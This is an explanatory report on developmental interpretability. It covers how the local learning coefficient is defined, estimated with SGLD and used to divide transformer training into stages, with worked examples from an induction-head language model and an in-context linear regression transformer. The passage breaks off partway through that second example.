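# Finding developmental stages in neural network training without a circuit to look for

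## The question and the ideas it rests on

Developmental interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies how the internal structure of a neural network forms during training. Most other interpretability research studies models only after training. A difficult question central to this newer field is whether a measurement on saved copies of a model can show that something has formed inside it when nobody knows beforehand what the model will learn.

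Researchers can already watch for abilities they have thought of in advance, but unforeseen ones are a worry, particularly for people concerned with AI safety. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares studying a finished model to an autopsy and argues that watching training would let developers intervene before an unsafe behaviour forms. They could only do so if they noticed signs of the behaviour in a partly trained model.

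### Training runs, attention heads and circuits

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) breaks a training run down into an architecture (the form of the function), a dataset, an objective that scores the network's performance, and a learning rule that adjusts the parameters. In a language model, the data are tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the objective is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. At each step, the training program takes a batch of text, works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss on it, and makes the change. The loss curve plots the loss against the number of steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one point in training.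 With a series of checkpoints, researchers can later measure things that nobody thought to measure at the time.

Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training, along with every activation (the intermediate numbers the network computes on its way to an answer). They think training is hard to understand because it is complex, not because it is hidden. The usual summary is the loss curve, which averages over every kind of prediction the model makes. Suppose a model acquires a skill that matters for one token in ten thousand, and its loss on those tokens drops from 6 to 1. The average loss falls by only 0.0005, which would be too small to notice on a plot even if the model acquired the skill suddenly.

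Nearly all the models studied are transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer processes text in layers, which contain attention heads that move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head assigns a weight to every earlier token and copies information from the heavily weighted ones. Half of the head's parameters determine the weights, and the other half determine what it copies. A circuit is a set of components, often several heads in different layers, that together carry out an identifiable computation.

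The best-studied circuit contains the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. After [A][B] ... [A], it predicts [B]. Suppose a story mentions "Captain Oyelaran" and each word is one token. When "Captain" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "Oyelaran", even if that name never appeared in training. This takes two heads working in sequence. A previous-token head in an early layer records at each position which token came before it, so the position of "Oyelaran" holds the information "preceded by Captain". At the second "Captain", the induction head, in a later layer, searches for a position with a matching record, finds "Oyelaran" and predicts it.

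A transformer made only of attention heads needs at least two layers to build the circuit, because the second head reads what the first has written. Kendiukhov describes what such small models can learn at each depth. With no attention layers, a model can learn only which token tends to follow which. One layer adds patterns with a gap, where a token seen some way back changes the odds of what comes next. Two layers allow induction. The same review reports the finding that made induction heads famous, from a 2022 study of 34 transformers by Olsson and colleagues. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, when its induction heads formed. The change leaves a visible bump in the loss curve, called the induction bump.

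### Starting from a skill, or starting from a change

There are two ways to go looking for something like this across a set of checkpoints.

Top-down detection starts with a skill or a circuit. The researcher decides what to look for, writes a score for it, and computes the score at every checkpoint. For induction heads, the score might be how much attention a head puts on the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one; when the score jumps, the head has formed. Benchmarks work this way too, as do probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a chosen property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's activations. Researchers know what a change in the score represents because they chose what to measure. But they have to choose it in advance, and a model could develop something quite large without changing any score they had thought to write.

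In bottom-up detection, the researcher computes a quantity that refers to no particular skill, looks for the point in training where it shifts, and only then asks what happened there. This can in principle catch developments nobody foresaw, but it leaves a lot of work for afterwards, since the shift could come from a new circuit, the dissolution of an old one, a change in the training settings or noise in the measurement. Many experiments mix the approaches by finding a boundary bottom-up and then explaining it with existing top-down scores. This is reasonable, but the explanation can then include only things that somebody had already thought of.

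The most studied bottom-up quantity is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. The loss forms a landscape in which each point is a possible setting of the parameters and the height is the loss at that setting. A trained model sits on low ground. In some directions the ground rises immediately, while in others it stays level for a long way because many different settings produce the same behaviour. The LLC measures how fast the volume of nearby settings that are nearly as good as the model shrinks as the standard for "nearly" tightens. A low value means that the volume shrinks slowly because many parameter changes barely affect performance, a condition called degeneracy. A high value means that the model's performance depends on many parameters staying close to their current values.

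The 2023 post that brought the LLC to a wider audience was *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*. In the comments, its authors used a comparison with software to give an intuition, not a result, for why slack should be related to circuits. Two modules in a code base pass information through an interface, and a programmer can often rewrite the interface without changing what passes through it or what happens inside either module. The places where such free changes are possible reveal something about where one module ends and the next begins.

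In a discussion headed *We have pretty robust measurements of complexity of algorithms from SLT* (SLT is singular learning theory, the mathematics from which the LLC comes), a sceptic questioned this link, asking for the best evidence that the LLC rises with the complexity of the algorithm a model implements, and whether anyone understands a model's circuits well enough to assign them a complexity. Someone replied that in theory the link holds almost by definition, and that the open question is whether the sampling methods used to estimate the LLC settle on reasonable values. An estimate can detect changes without measuring complexity correctly, as long as it moves when structure forms and stays fairly steady when none does, which experiments can check.

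However good the LLC estimates get, they have two limits. First, *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* states that two models with different learning coefficients differ qualitatively, but that equal coefficients do not show that two models are alike. The same holds for two checkpoints of a single run, so a flat stretch in the LLC curve does not prove that nothing formed. Second, the LLC describes the landscape of the same averaged loss that hides rare skills. The shape of that landscape can change while the loss stays the same, so the LLC may pick up what the loss curve misses. How rare a skill can be before the LLC estimate misses it too is an empirical question.

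### The 2023 exchange

The question in its present form goes back to the comments under that post, which appeared on the Alignment Forum and its sister site LessWrong. The post argued that most of the risk lies in sudden, undesired changes to a model's values or capabilities, and presented LLC estimation as a first step towards tools for detecting them. Its authors expected such transitions to be common in larger models but "hidden". When a reader asked what that meant, they explained that if the loss is an average over many thousands of subtasks, a circuit that serves one of them can appear suddenly while barely changing the loss.

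One commenter then asked whether the measure could predict the emergence of capabilities, and in particular whether it could help to spot "previously-unknown capabilities" that no existing benchmark covers. The commenter thought this would be hard to test, because striking new capabilities tend to appear in very expensive models, and the models available for comparison are too far apart in size. If an ability is missing at one billion parameters and present at ten billion, measuring the complexity of those two models reveals little about the point in between where it appeared. The commenter proposed the induction bump as a cheap substitute. It happens in small models, which researchers can train many times with variations, checking how the complexity measure behaves around the bump in each run.

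The authors replied about the unknown capabilities, "That's our hope as well." They added that in early work on small transformers trained to do linear regression, the LLC seemed to reveal transitions that the loss did not. On the obstacle, they said they cared mainly about emergence over training time within one model rather than across model sizes, a distinction that has shaped the field's experiments since. The main cost of studying this is storage for checkpoints, which is cheap. But it requires a run with closely spaced checkpoints, and for large models they would have to train their own or find a laboratory willing to collaborate.

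The proposal was sensible, but it answers a smaller question than the one that prompted it. Researchers already knew about the induction bump, knew roughly when to expect it, and could see it in the loss. If the LLC curve changes there, that is a calibration result, showing that the method can detect a known stage. A method that failed this test would be hard to take seriously, but passing it leaves open whether the LLC curve would also reveal a stage nobody knew about, and whether researchers could tell what that stage was.

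Jesse Hoogland, who directs Timaeus, a singular learning theory and developmental interpretability organisation, later reported that the LLC curve split the induction bump in two. Previous-token heads started to form in the first part, and the rest of the circuit finished forming in the second. During the first part, the loss changed only slightly while the estimated complexity fell, and he wrote that he and his colleagues were still unclear what that simplification was structurally. This result is somewhat more than calibration, since the usual account describes a single bump, but the previous-token heads and induction heads that explain the division were already familiar.

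Another reader in the same thread asked why dangerous capabilities should be expected to arrive in jumps. In grokking, where a network memorises its training data and only much later learns to generalise from it, the part of the network that generalises seems to strengthen gradually. The authors conceded that some dangerous capabilities may well develop smoothly. They gave priority to sudden ones because nobody can anticipate them, and noted that a subnetwork can grow steadily while its effect on the model's output does not. That is a fair reason to start with sudden changes, but a method that looks for boundaries in a curve may miss a capability that builds up evenly over a whole run.

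### A yardstick for discovery

Claims to have "found" something with these tools vary a good deal in what they cover. Filan (2024), in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, a podcast interview, introduced Hoogland's work as using a refined LLC, which is an LLC computed for one component of a model or on one kind of data, to find a new circuit in language models. The verb leaves open whether the measurement picked out the components, whether it also showed what they do, and how much the researchers suspected beforehand. To keep such claims comparable, the same questions go to every experiment discussed from here on:

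- Did the method give timing (when something changed), location (in which components) or identification (what those components compute)?
- Did anyone know of the structure beforehand?
- Did the total loss curve already show the change?
- Did the researchers confirm the finding with an intervention?

This report judges the studies by its own standard, which the researchers did not agree to. Several of them had other aims, such as testing the theory, so a good study can look modest by this standard.

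A method can detect when a change happens without showing where in the network it happens or what structure is forming. An LLC for the whole model is a single number per checkpoint, so by itself it can give only the timing. Prior knowledge can also influence the analysis without anyone noticing. Someone who knows when induction heads form can, in good faith, adjust an estimator's settings until a boundary appears at that point, but nobody has that help with an unknown structure. The loss curve takes no extra computation, so a method that only marks changes already visible in it has not yet justified the computation it uses.

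Kendiukhov recounts two problems with early work on probes. A probe may detect a property in a model's activations that the model doesn't use, or it may compute the property itself. Researchers therefore turned to interventions, in which they change the model and observe the result. In activation patching, for example, they run a model on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, store one component's output, and insert it while the model processes a sentence about the Colosseum. If the model's answer changes from Rome to Paris, that component has a causal role in the answer. In ablation, they remove a component and check whether performance suffers.

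Both techniques test what a component does at one checkpoint. A claim about a stage of training needs more evidence, because a structure can form at the same step as a boundary in the curve without the two being connected. The direct check is to retrain the model with a change to its architecture or data that makes the structure form earlier, later or not at all, and see whether the boundary moves with it. Each check requires a new training run, which is practical for a two-layer model but less practical for a large one.

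## How a learning-coefficient curve is computed and cut into stages

Researchers have to check that an unexpected stage boundary isn't an artifact of the procedure. A sampling algorithm with several settings produces the LLC curve, and dividing the curve into stages requires further choices.

### Volume near a minimum

Take a point w₀ in parameter space where the loss L has a local minimum, and draw a small ball around it. Choose a tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of those points in the ball whose loss lies within ε of the loss at w₀. As ε shrinks towards zero, V(ε) shrinks too. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC as the exponent λ in

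V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number, the local multiplicity. In the examples below m equals 1, so the logarithmic factor disappears. Halving the tolerance then divides the volume by 2^λ, which means that λ is the number of extra bits it takes to pin the parameters down to half the error.

Three landscapes with two parameters, each with a minimum at the origin, show how the exponent behaves.

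- **w₁² + w₂².** The points with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1.
- **w₁⁴ + w₂⁴.** The low-loss region keeps its shape as ε shrinks, and its width in each direction goes down as the fourth root of ε. The area goes down as √ε, so λ = 1/2.
- **w₁²w₂⁴.** The loss is zero along both axes, so the low-loss region is a cross. Inside the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, its area is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). For small ε only the fourth root matters, so λ = 1/4.

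At ε = 0.0001 the areas are about 0.0003, 0.04 and 0.76.

When a loss is a sum of terms that each depend on one parameter, each parameter adds 1/2 to λ if the loss rises quadratically with it, 1/4 if the rise is quartic, and 0 if the parameter has no effect. If the loss rises quadratically with all d parameters, λ = d/2, which is why people describe the LLC as a kind of effective parameter count. The contributions do not add when parameters multiply each other. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ has λ = 1/4, the smaller of the two parameters' contributions.

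Steepness does not affect λ. The low-loss disc of 100w₁² + 100w₂² has a hundredth of the area of the disc for w₁² + w₂², but both shrink at the same rate as the loss threshold falls, so λ is still 1. For this reason, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues advise against picturing a low LLC as a broad basin in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024).

The older way to measure flatness uses the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. For w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, these are 12w₁², 12w₂² and, for the mixed term, 0. For w₁²w₂⁴, they are 2w₂⁴, 12w₁²w₂² and, for the mixed term, 8w₁w₂³. All of them are zero at the origin, so both landscapes have the same Hessian there, as does a perfectly flat landscape with λ = 0. No statistic based on the Hessian at that point can distinguish the first two, although their learning coefficients differ by a factor of two.

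A model can have a high λ while computing something simple. Lau and colleagues construct a one-parameter model that blends two functions, w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ returns its input unchanged and f₂ is a random lookup table. The coefficient is 1/2 where the model implements the trivial function and 1/16 where it implements the lookup table, because small changes in w near zero barely affect the loss. So λ measures how much information it takes to steer this particular model to this particular solution. They consider the example contrived, and think that λ may track the complexity of the function more closely in real networks, where parameters act more like source code than like tuning knobs. That is still a hope, so the sceptic's question about complexity and the LLC remains open.

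### Estimating λ by sampling

Nobody can measure a volume in three million dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead sample parameter settings near the checkpoint, favouring those with low loss, and see how much worse they are on average. The samples come from a probability distribution called the localized posterior:

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w₀‖² )

Here n is the number of data points, β is an inverse temperature, and γ sets the strength of a tether to the checkpoint w₀. The estimate is

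λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at the checkpoint)

If there were no tether and the volume of points with excess loss below ε were proportional to ε^λ, the excess loss of a random sample would follow a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying this mean by nβ gives λ. In a degenerate landscape, the sampler finds many settings almost as good as the checkpoint, so the average excess loss is small.

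For their main language model, a two-layer attention-only transformer with about 3 million parameters, Hoogland and colleagues used nβ = 100/ln 100 ≈ 21.7, where 100 is the batch size. If the sampled models' average loss is 1 nat above the checkpoint's (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural), the estimated learning coefficient is 21.7, and if it is 2 nats above, the estimate is 43.4.

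These are small numbers for such a model. If all 3 million parameters affected the loss quadratically, the true λ would be 1.5 million, and the loss would have to rise by about 69,000 nats for the estimate to reach that figure. Guessing uniformly among the 5,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary gives a loss of only 8.5 nats. The estimate is therefore hard to read as a literal count of effective parameters. Lau and colleagues similarly find that, when a network's true coefficient is unknown, estimates are useful for comparing models that share a context. A developmental curve is such a comparison, since only its rises and falls matter.

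Drawing the samples is the expensive part. The usual method is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Starting at the checkpoint, each step changes the parameters by

Δw = (η/2) · [ −nβ·∇L_batch(w) + γ·(w₀ − w) ] + random noise of variance η

The gradient term moves the parameters towards lower loss on the current batch, the tether pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise pushes them in random directions. A sequence of such steps is a chain, and researchers average over several chains.

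The inverse temperature β multiplies the dataset size n, and the product nβ sets how strongly the loss is weighted relative to the noise. Lau and colleagues set β = 1/ln n, following their theory. With a million data points, nβ is about 72,000, so the step size has to be tiny to keep the gradient term from getting too large. The gradient term is then much larger than the noise, and the chain explores very slowly. Hoogland and colleagues therefore sampled at a much higher temperature, using the batch size m in place of n in the formula, which gives nβ = m/ln m.

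The tether strength γ decides how local the measurement is. They recommend making it as small as possible without letting the chains wander off to a better solution. The step size η has to be large enough for the estimate to settle within the length of a chain and small enough to keep the calculation stable. Their settings for the language model, and for a smaller transformer trained on synthetic regression problems, were these:

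| | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 3 million | about 50,000 |
| Chains | 20 | 10 |
| Steps per chain | 200 | 5,000 (first 1,000 discarded) |
| Batch size | 100 | 1,024 |
| nβ | 21.7 | 66.7 |
| γ | 100 | 13.3 |
| Step size η | 0.001 | 0.0003 |

The regression model's nβ does not follow the m/ln m rule, which would give 148 for a batch of 1,024. This does not affect the shape of a curve computed with one setting throughout, but it is another reason not to compare the heights of different models' curves.

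### How the sampler fails, and what it costs

Hoogland and colleagues describe three ways the sampling can go wrong. If the gradient term is too large, the calculation becomes unstable and the estimate diverges. If the step size is too small, the estimate is still climbing when the chain ends. If the tether is too weak, the chain escapes to parameters with a lower loss than the checkpoint's, which can make the estimate negative. A true LLC is always positive, so a negative estimate is clearly wrong. They diagnose these problems with a trace, a plot of the running estimate against the number of steps taken, which should level off.

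The chain can diverge at earlier checkpoints even with settings that work well at the end of training, so the team tuned the settings on final checkpoints and then tried them on a selection of earlier ones. A less obvious problem occurs when the chain partially escapes to slightly better parameters, which makes the estimate too low but still positive. On a curve, this error would look like the model becoming simpler.

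They also reset the random seed before each checkpoint's estimate, so every checkpoint receives the same noise and batches. This smooths the curve, and they report that it doesn't change the overall shape. But it also tends to make errors at neighbouring checkpoints similar, so a smooth curve is weaker evidence of precise estimates than it seems.

The best check on accuracy comes from deep linear networks, which are stacks of layers with no nonlinear step between them. A single matrix could compute the same function as such a network, but the network's loss landscape is complicated, and mathematicians have worked out its exact learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates matched the theoretical values in networks of up to 100 million parameters, both at minima known in advance and at minima found by ordinary training. This is a strong result for the sampler, but it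 covers only finished networks of an unusually simple kind, and nobody has exact values for a transformer to compare with.

In the same paper, an image classifier (ResNet18, trained on a standard set of small photographs) had a lower LLC when trained with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum, even though the training loss mostly fell to zero whatever the setting. The experiments compared whole runs and did not change settings midway. Still, a scheduled change in the learning rate may well bend an LLC curve with no new circuit involved, so an analyst would want to know the schedule before interpreting a boundary.

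One SGLD step takes about as much computation as one training step. The language model's 20 chains of 200 steps come to 4,000 steps per checkpoint, so a hundred checkpoints would need 400,000 steps. Hoogland and colleagues used around 200 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to estimate the curve for this small model. They used fewer chains for repeat runs, which reduced the time to about 2 hours per run on a TPU, Google's machine-learning chip. The regression model took up to 72 CPU-hours.

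They expect 100 to 10,000 samples per checkpoint to be enough regardless of model size. If so, the compute needed for each estimate grows only as fast as the compute for a training step, and a longer run adds few extra estimates when checkpoints are spaced evenly in logarithmic time. They did not test this in a large model. Settings that work in small models may not carry over to large ones, because noise that is small in each weight adds up over many weights.

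### Why the theory suggests stages

The reason to expect an LLC curve to show stages comes from Bayesian statistics. Bayesian learning does not follow a path through parameter space as training does. It gives every parameter setting a probability in the light of n data points, and one can ask which region of the landscape holds most of the probability. The answer depends on a quantity called the free energy of the region, which is lower when the region holds more probability. Sumio Watanabe, who founded singular learning theory, showed that for a region around a minimum w₀ it is approximately

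F ≈ n·L(w₀) + λ·ln n

plus smaller terms. The first part penalises a high loss and the second a high λ. The loss penalty grows in proportion to n, while the complexity penalty grows only with its logarithm, so the balance shifts as data accumulate.

Suppose region A has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and region B has a loss of 0.45 and a coefficient of 50.

| Data points n | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Preferred |
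|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 795 | A |
| 7,100 | 3,639 | 3,638 | about equal |
| 20,000 | 10,099 | 9,495 | B |

The more probable region switches from A to B where 0.05n = 40·ln n, near n = 7,100. The change is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. At 7,000 data points, A is about 60 times as probable as B, but with only 200 more, B is about 110 times as probable as A. In singular learning theory, such a jump is called a Bayesian phase transition. A sequence of them would look like a staircase, with long periods in one region and sudden moves to another with lower loss and higher λ.

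Applying this picture to neural network training is an analogy. In the formula, n is the number of data points, whereas the horizontal axis of an LLC curve shows training steps. Ordinary training (stochastic gradient descent, or SGD) moves a single point through the landscape, and that point can't jump to a distant region just because the region has a lower free energy. Lau and colleagues note that the LLC's role in determining which solutions are more likely has a rigorous basis only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect it also applies to SGD.

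### The toy autoencoder

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared the two processes in a network small enough to work out on paper. It is an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input after passing it through a narrow layer. Here six inputs pass through a layer of two numbers, and only one input is active in each training example. The network represents inputs as arrows in the plane, and in its good solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The pentagon solution represents five inputs and ignores the sixth, while the hexagon solution represents all six.

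Theory gives the pentagon a loss of 0.0687 and a λ of 7, and the hexagon a loss of 0.0482 and a λ of 8.5. The hexagon's λ is 1.5 higher because it constrains three more parameters, the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and its bias, and each contributes 1/2. Chen and colleagues used the free energy formula to predict that the Bayesian posterior would move from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 data points. When they sampled from the posterior, it moved between 600 and 700.

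They then trained the network with SGD, starting close to a four-cornered solution to make transitions easy to observe. The loss dropped suddenly from one plateau to the next, and each plateau matched the loss of a solution in the team's catalogue. The estimated LLC rose sharply at each drop in loss. They call the pair of curves "opposing staircases".

This is good evidence that an LLC curve can follow real reorganisations inside a network. Transitions in training match transitions in the Bayesian posterior less closely. Chen and colleagues never saw the pentagon-to-hexagon transition, the clearest one in the posterior, in their SGD runs, and they state that the two kinds of transition need not be related. They propose a weaker hypothesis, that each transition in training has a Bayesian transition behind it, even if many Bayesian transitions never happen in training. Their analysis supported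 this for all but two of the transitions they saw in SGD, and was inconclusive for those two.

The experiment is better read as a calibration of the LLC than as a discovery made with it. The LLC showed when changes happened, but every jump coincided with a drop that was already visible in the loss, and the researchers could identify the structures because they had derived the polygons mathematically and could plot the arrows. The estimator also gave negative values for the most degenerate solutions, although it still ranked them in the right order. This is reassuring for a method that relies on relative changes, but it gives less reason to trust any single value.

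### From a curve to a set of boundaries

In the autoencoder, the plateaus are long and the transitions are brief. Hoogland and colleagues expected larger models to change gradually, with short pauses between changes. They therefore treat the pauses, when the LLC is briefly steady, as boundaries, and the periods of change between them as developmental stages. The term "boundary" is easy to misread because it suggests a moment when something happens.

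The procedure runs as follows.

1. Estimate the LLC at each saved checkpoint.
2. Fit a smooth curve through the noisy estimates with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that interpolates between points and averages out some of the noise.
3. Compute the slope of the smooth curve against the logarithm of training time. The LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on, and the logarithm compensates for this.
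4. Mark a boundary wherever the slope is zero.

The boundary is easy to find at a peak or a trough, where the slope crosses zero. But a curve can also rise, level off and rise again, and the slope on the plateau may come close to zero without reaching it. In these cases the researchers accept a boundary if the absolute slope falls below a set tolerance. They also require the curve to be flatter there than at neighbouring points, because otherwise a single plateau would produce several boundaries.

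On the language model, this gave boundaries at about 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 steps, which divide training into five stages. The team then computed scores for various skills and structures to see what had changed in each stage.

In the first stage, the model learned to predict the next token from the current one alone, and its loss ended only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible for that strategy. In the second, it learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use each token's position in the text. Setting the model's position information to zero barely changed the loss before the boundary at 900 steps but clearly raised it afterward. The third and fourth stages are the two halves of the induction bump. The researchers found no significant change in the fifth.

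The position test is an intervention that ties a change in how the model works to a particular boundary. Otherwise, the team used the LLC to time the developments and identified them using scores chosen because earlier research had described these skills in small transformers. Hoogland and colleagues don't claim to have found every development in the run, and they expect only fairly large changes to register in the curve.

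### In what sense the boundaries are automatic

Hoogland and colleagues write that once the settings are in place, stages can be identified "without further human judgment". They also list four choices to which the boundaries are sensitive:

- the intervals between checkpoints
- the amount of smoothing
- whether to measure the slope against time or against its logarithm
- the tolerance for a slope that is nearly zero

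Checkpoint spacing limits which stages can be detected. The stage in which the LLC falls lasts from about step 6,500 to step 8,500. Someone who saved ten checkpoints for every tenfold increase in training time would have checkpoints at steps 6,310, 7,943 and 10,000. Only one LLC estimate would fall inside the stage, and one noisy point is poor evidence of a stage. Researchers who know about the induction bump can save extra checkpoints around it, but a search for unknown structure needs dense checkpoints throughout training, and each one requires another few thousand SGLD steps.

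Too little smoothing leaves noisy peaks and troughs that the procedure marks as boundaries, while too much merges a short stage with its neighbours. The language model's fifth stage might divide further late in training, where the estimates are noisiest, but the team declined to draw conclusions from this.

The choice between ordinary and logarithmic time matters only for shelves. The slope against the logarithm of time equals the ordinary slope multiplied by the time elapsed, so peaks and troughs, where the slope is exactly zero, stay in the same place on both scales. But a shelf that still drifts upwards by 0.001 per step has a logarithmic slope of 1 at step 1,000 and 100 at step 100,000. With a fixed tolerance for how far the slope can be from zero, that shelf could count as a boundary early in training but not late. On an ordinary time scale, it would count in both places or neither.

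The procedure is automatic in that the same settings on the same curve give the same boundaries. This lets other people reproduce a division and prevents researchers from moving individual boundaries by hand. Choosing the settings still takes judgment, and in this case the people who chose them knew when induction heads tend to form.

The team trained the language model with five random seeds. The first four stages appeared every time, so they are unlikely to be accidents of sampling noise in one run. The last stage split into two in three of the runs. Repetition is only a partial check, though, because all five runs share an architecture, a dataset and a set of known landmarks. A harder test would fix all the settings on one kind of model and then apply them unchanged to another kind whose development nobody had examined.

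### Gaps between the theory and the curve

The definition of the LLC assumes a local minimum, but a checkpoint in the middle of training is not at one, since the loss is still falling. If the loss landscape around a checkpoint is a plain slope with a gradient of length g, the estimator's formula gives −(nβ)²g²/γ, which is −4.7g² at the language model's settings. The sampling chain moves downhill and the estimate comes out too low, by an amount that shrinks as the localization strength γ increases. This fits Hoogland and colleagues' report that estimates were stable throughout training if the localization was strong enough. They find it surprising that the method works far from a minimum and consider the explanation an open problem. They suggest that the estimator may be measuring the LLC of a different landscape, in which the current checkpoint is at a resting point.

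A strong tether also makes the LLC estimate sensitive to steepness, which doesn't affect the exact LLC. If the loss in one direction is a·w²/2, that direction contributes half of nβa/(nβa + γ) to the estimate, where the exact value is 1/2. With nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100, a direction needs a curvature of about 4.6 to contribute even half of what it should, and much shallower directions contribute very little. An estimated LLC could therefore rise because directions that already mattered became steeper, with no loss of degeneracy. Lau and colleagues conjecture that, under suitable conditions on γ, the quantity behind their estimator equals the true LLC. Their experiments are consistent with this, but they haven't proved it or worked out the conditions.

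The theory also assumes independent examples, whereas a language model's loss adds up predictions over overlapping stretches of the same text. Hoogland and colleagues tested a version of the loss without the overlap on the regression model. The checkpoints they compared had the same order and nearly the same values, apart from the final one. This mismatch looks minor next to the others.

Stages in which the LLC falls are harder to explain. In the crossover calculation, more data always favours the region with lower loss, and the move is from a low λ to a high one. If B had both a lower loss and a lower λ than A, the two leading terms would favour it from the start and there would be no crossover. Yet the language model's LLC falls between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and the regression model's falls over a much longer period. Hoogland and colleagues point out that lowering λ at a constant loss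 would also reduce the free energy, so a fall is compatible with the formula, but this doesn't explain its timing. They suggest that the language model's fall may be related to interactions between attention heads. No theory of neural network development yet accounts for these falls. An analyst who saw one in an unfamiliar model would first have to inspect the SGLD traces for escaping chains, and would then have little theory to help decide what kind of structure to look for.

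## A regression transformer studied without a target circuit

In their other transformer, the regression model of about 50,000 parameters, Hoogland and colleagues had no known circuit like the induction head to look for. Its LLC falls across two long stages late in training, when the loss curve is almost flat, so this model is a better test of whether the method can find something unexpected.

### Inferring a rule from examples

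The model learns in-context linear regression. Each training sequence has its own hidden task, a list of four random numbers. Each example in the sequence pairs an input, also four numbers, with an output. The output is the sum of each input number times the matching task number, plus a little noise. The model predicts eight outputs in turn, each from its input and the examples before it. Because the task changes with each sequence, storing it in the parameters doesn't help, and the model has to infer it from the examples.

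Suppose the task is a single number, the slope, and the examples so far are (1, 2.1) and (−0.5, −0.8). Ridge regression estimates the slope as Σxy/(Σx² + 0.125) = 2.5/1.375 ≈ 1.82, where 0.125 is the noise variance. For a next input of 2, it predicts about 3.64. Ordinary least squares leaves out the noise variance, so it gives a slope of 2.5/1.25 = 2 and predicts 4. The ridge estimate is smaller because tasks near zero are more common than tasks far from it, and some of the apparent slope may be noise. No other predictor has a lower average squared error on these data than ridge regression. When the task is four numbers, the formula uses matrices instead of these sums.

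So the researchers know what a perfect model would output and can measure how close the transformer gets. But they can't tell from the formula which components should compute the output, or in what order those components should form.

### Five stages, and what the loss already showed

The stage procedure put boundaries at 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000 steps of a 500,000-step run. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the same paper, lists how much the loss and the LLC changed in each stage:

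| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Model ignores the examples and predicts zero |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Worse on large inputs; normalization weights collapse |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The collapse spreads to earlier layers |
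| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing identified |

In LR1 the model learns the best prediction that ignores the examples. The average task is zero, so that prediction is also zero, and the model could have learned either to apply the average task or simply to output zero. To test this, Hoogland and colleagues trained other models on fixed sets of tasks whose average was not exactly zero. Those models came closer to the average-task prediction than to zero. They had a higher learning rate and, by mistake, lacked one matrix, but the result is still some evidence that the model learns the average task in LR1.

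In-context learning emerges unevenly in LR2. As the model starts to use the first few examples, its predictions late in the sequence get temporarily worse. From about step 23,000, it stops getting better at using the fifth to eighth examples, while its use of the first four keeps improving throughout the run.

Hoogland and colleagues state that the boundaries at 1,000 and 40,000 steps are visible in the loss curve. LR1 and LR2 account for 94% of the total fall in loss. Someone with only the loss curve would have found these first two stages and then a long, nearly flat tail, so any evidence that the LLC found something new has to come from the tail.

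### The late stages

Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the loss falls by 0.12, less than 5% of its total fall. Over the same period the LLC drops by 56, a third of what it had gained. Repeated LLC estimates with different sampling seeds had a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training. The LLC's fall in LR4 is ten times that. Its rise in LR5 is smaller than the standard deviation and may not be a real change, which would fit with nobody having found anything there.

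To find out what was changing, the team tested the model on inputs from a wider version of the training distribution, with a factor g setting the spread. Through LR3 and LR4, predictions on typical inputs kept getting slightly better, but predictions for g above about 3 got worse. Inputs that extreme are so rare in the training distribution that a run of any practical length would never include them, so the loss curve can't show the deterioration. The LLC can't show it directly either, because its samples also come from the ordinary data, so the fall in the LLC must reflect some other change in the parameters.

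The best candidate is a collapse in the layer-normalization weights. Layer normalization rescales a layer's activations to a standard size and then multiplies each one by a learned weight. If that weight goes to zero, the activation has no effect on what comes next. During LR3 and LR4, a large fraction of the weights in the final normalization step went to zero, as did many of the weights that turn activations into a prediction. By the end, the model's prediction depended on only a handful of dimensions. In LR4 the collapse also reached earlier normalization steps, particularly the one before the first attention layer.

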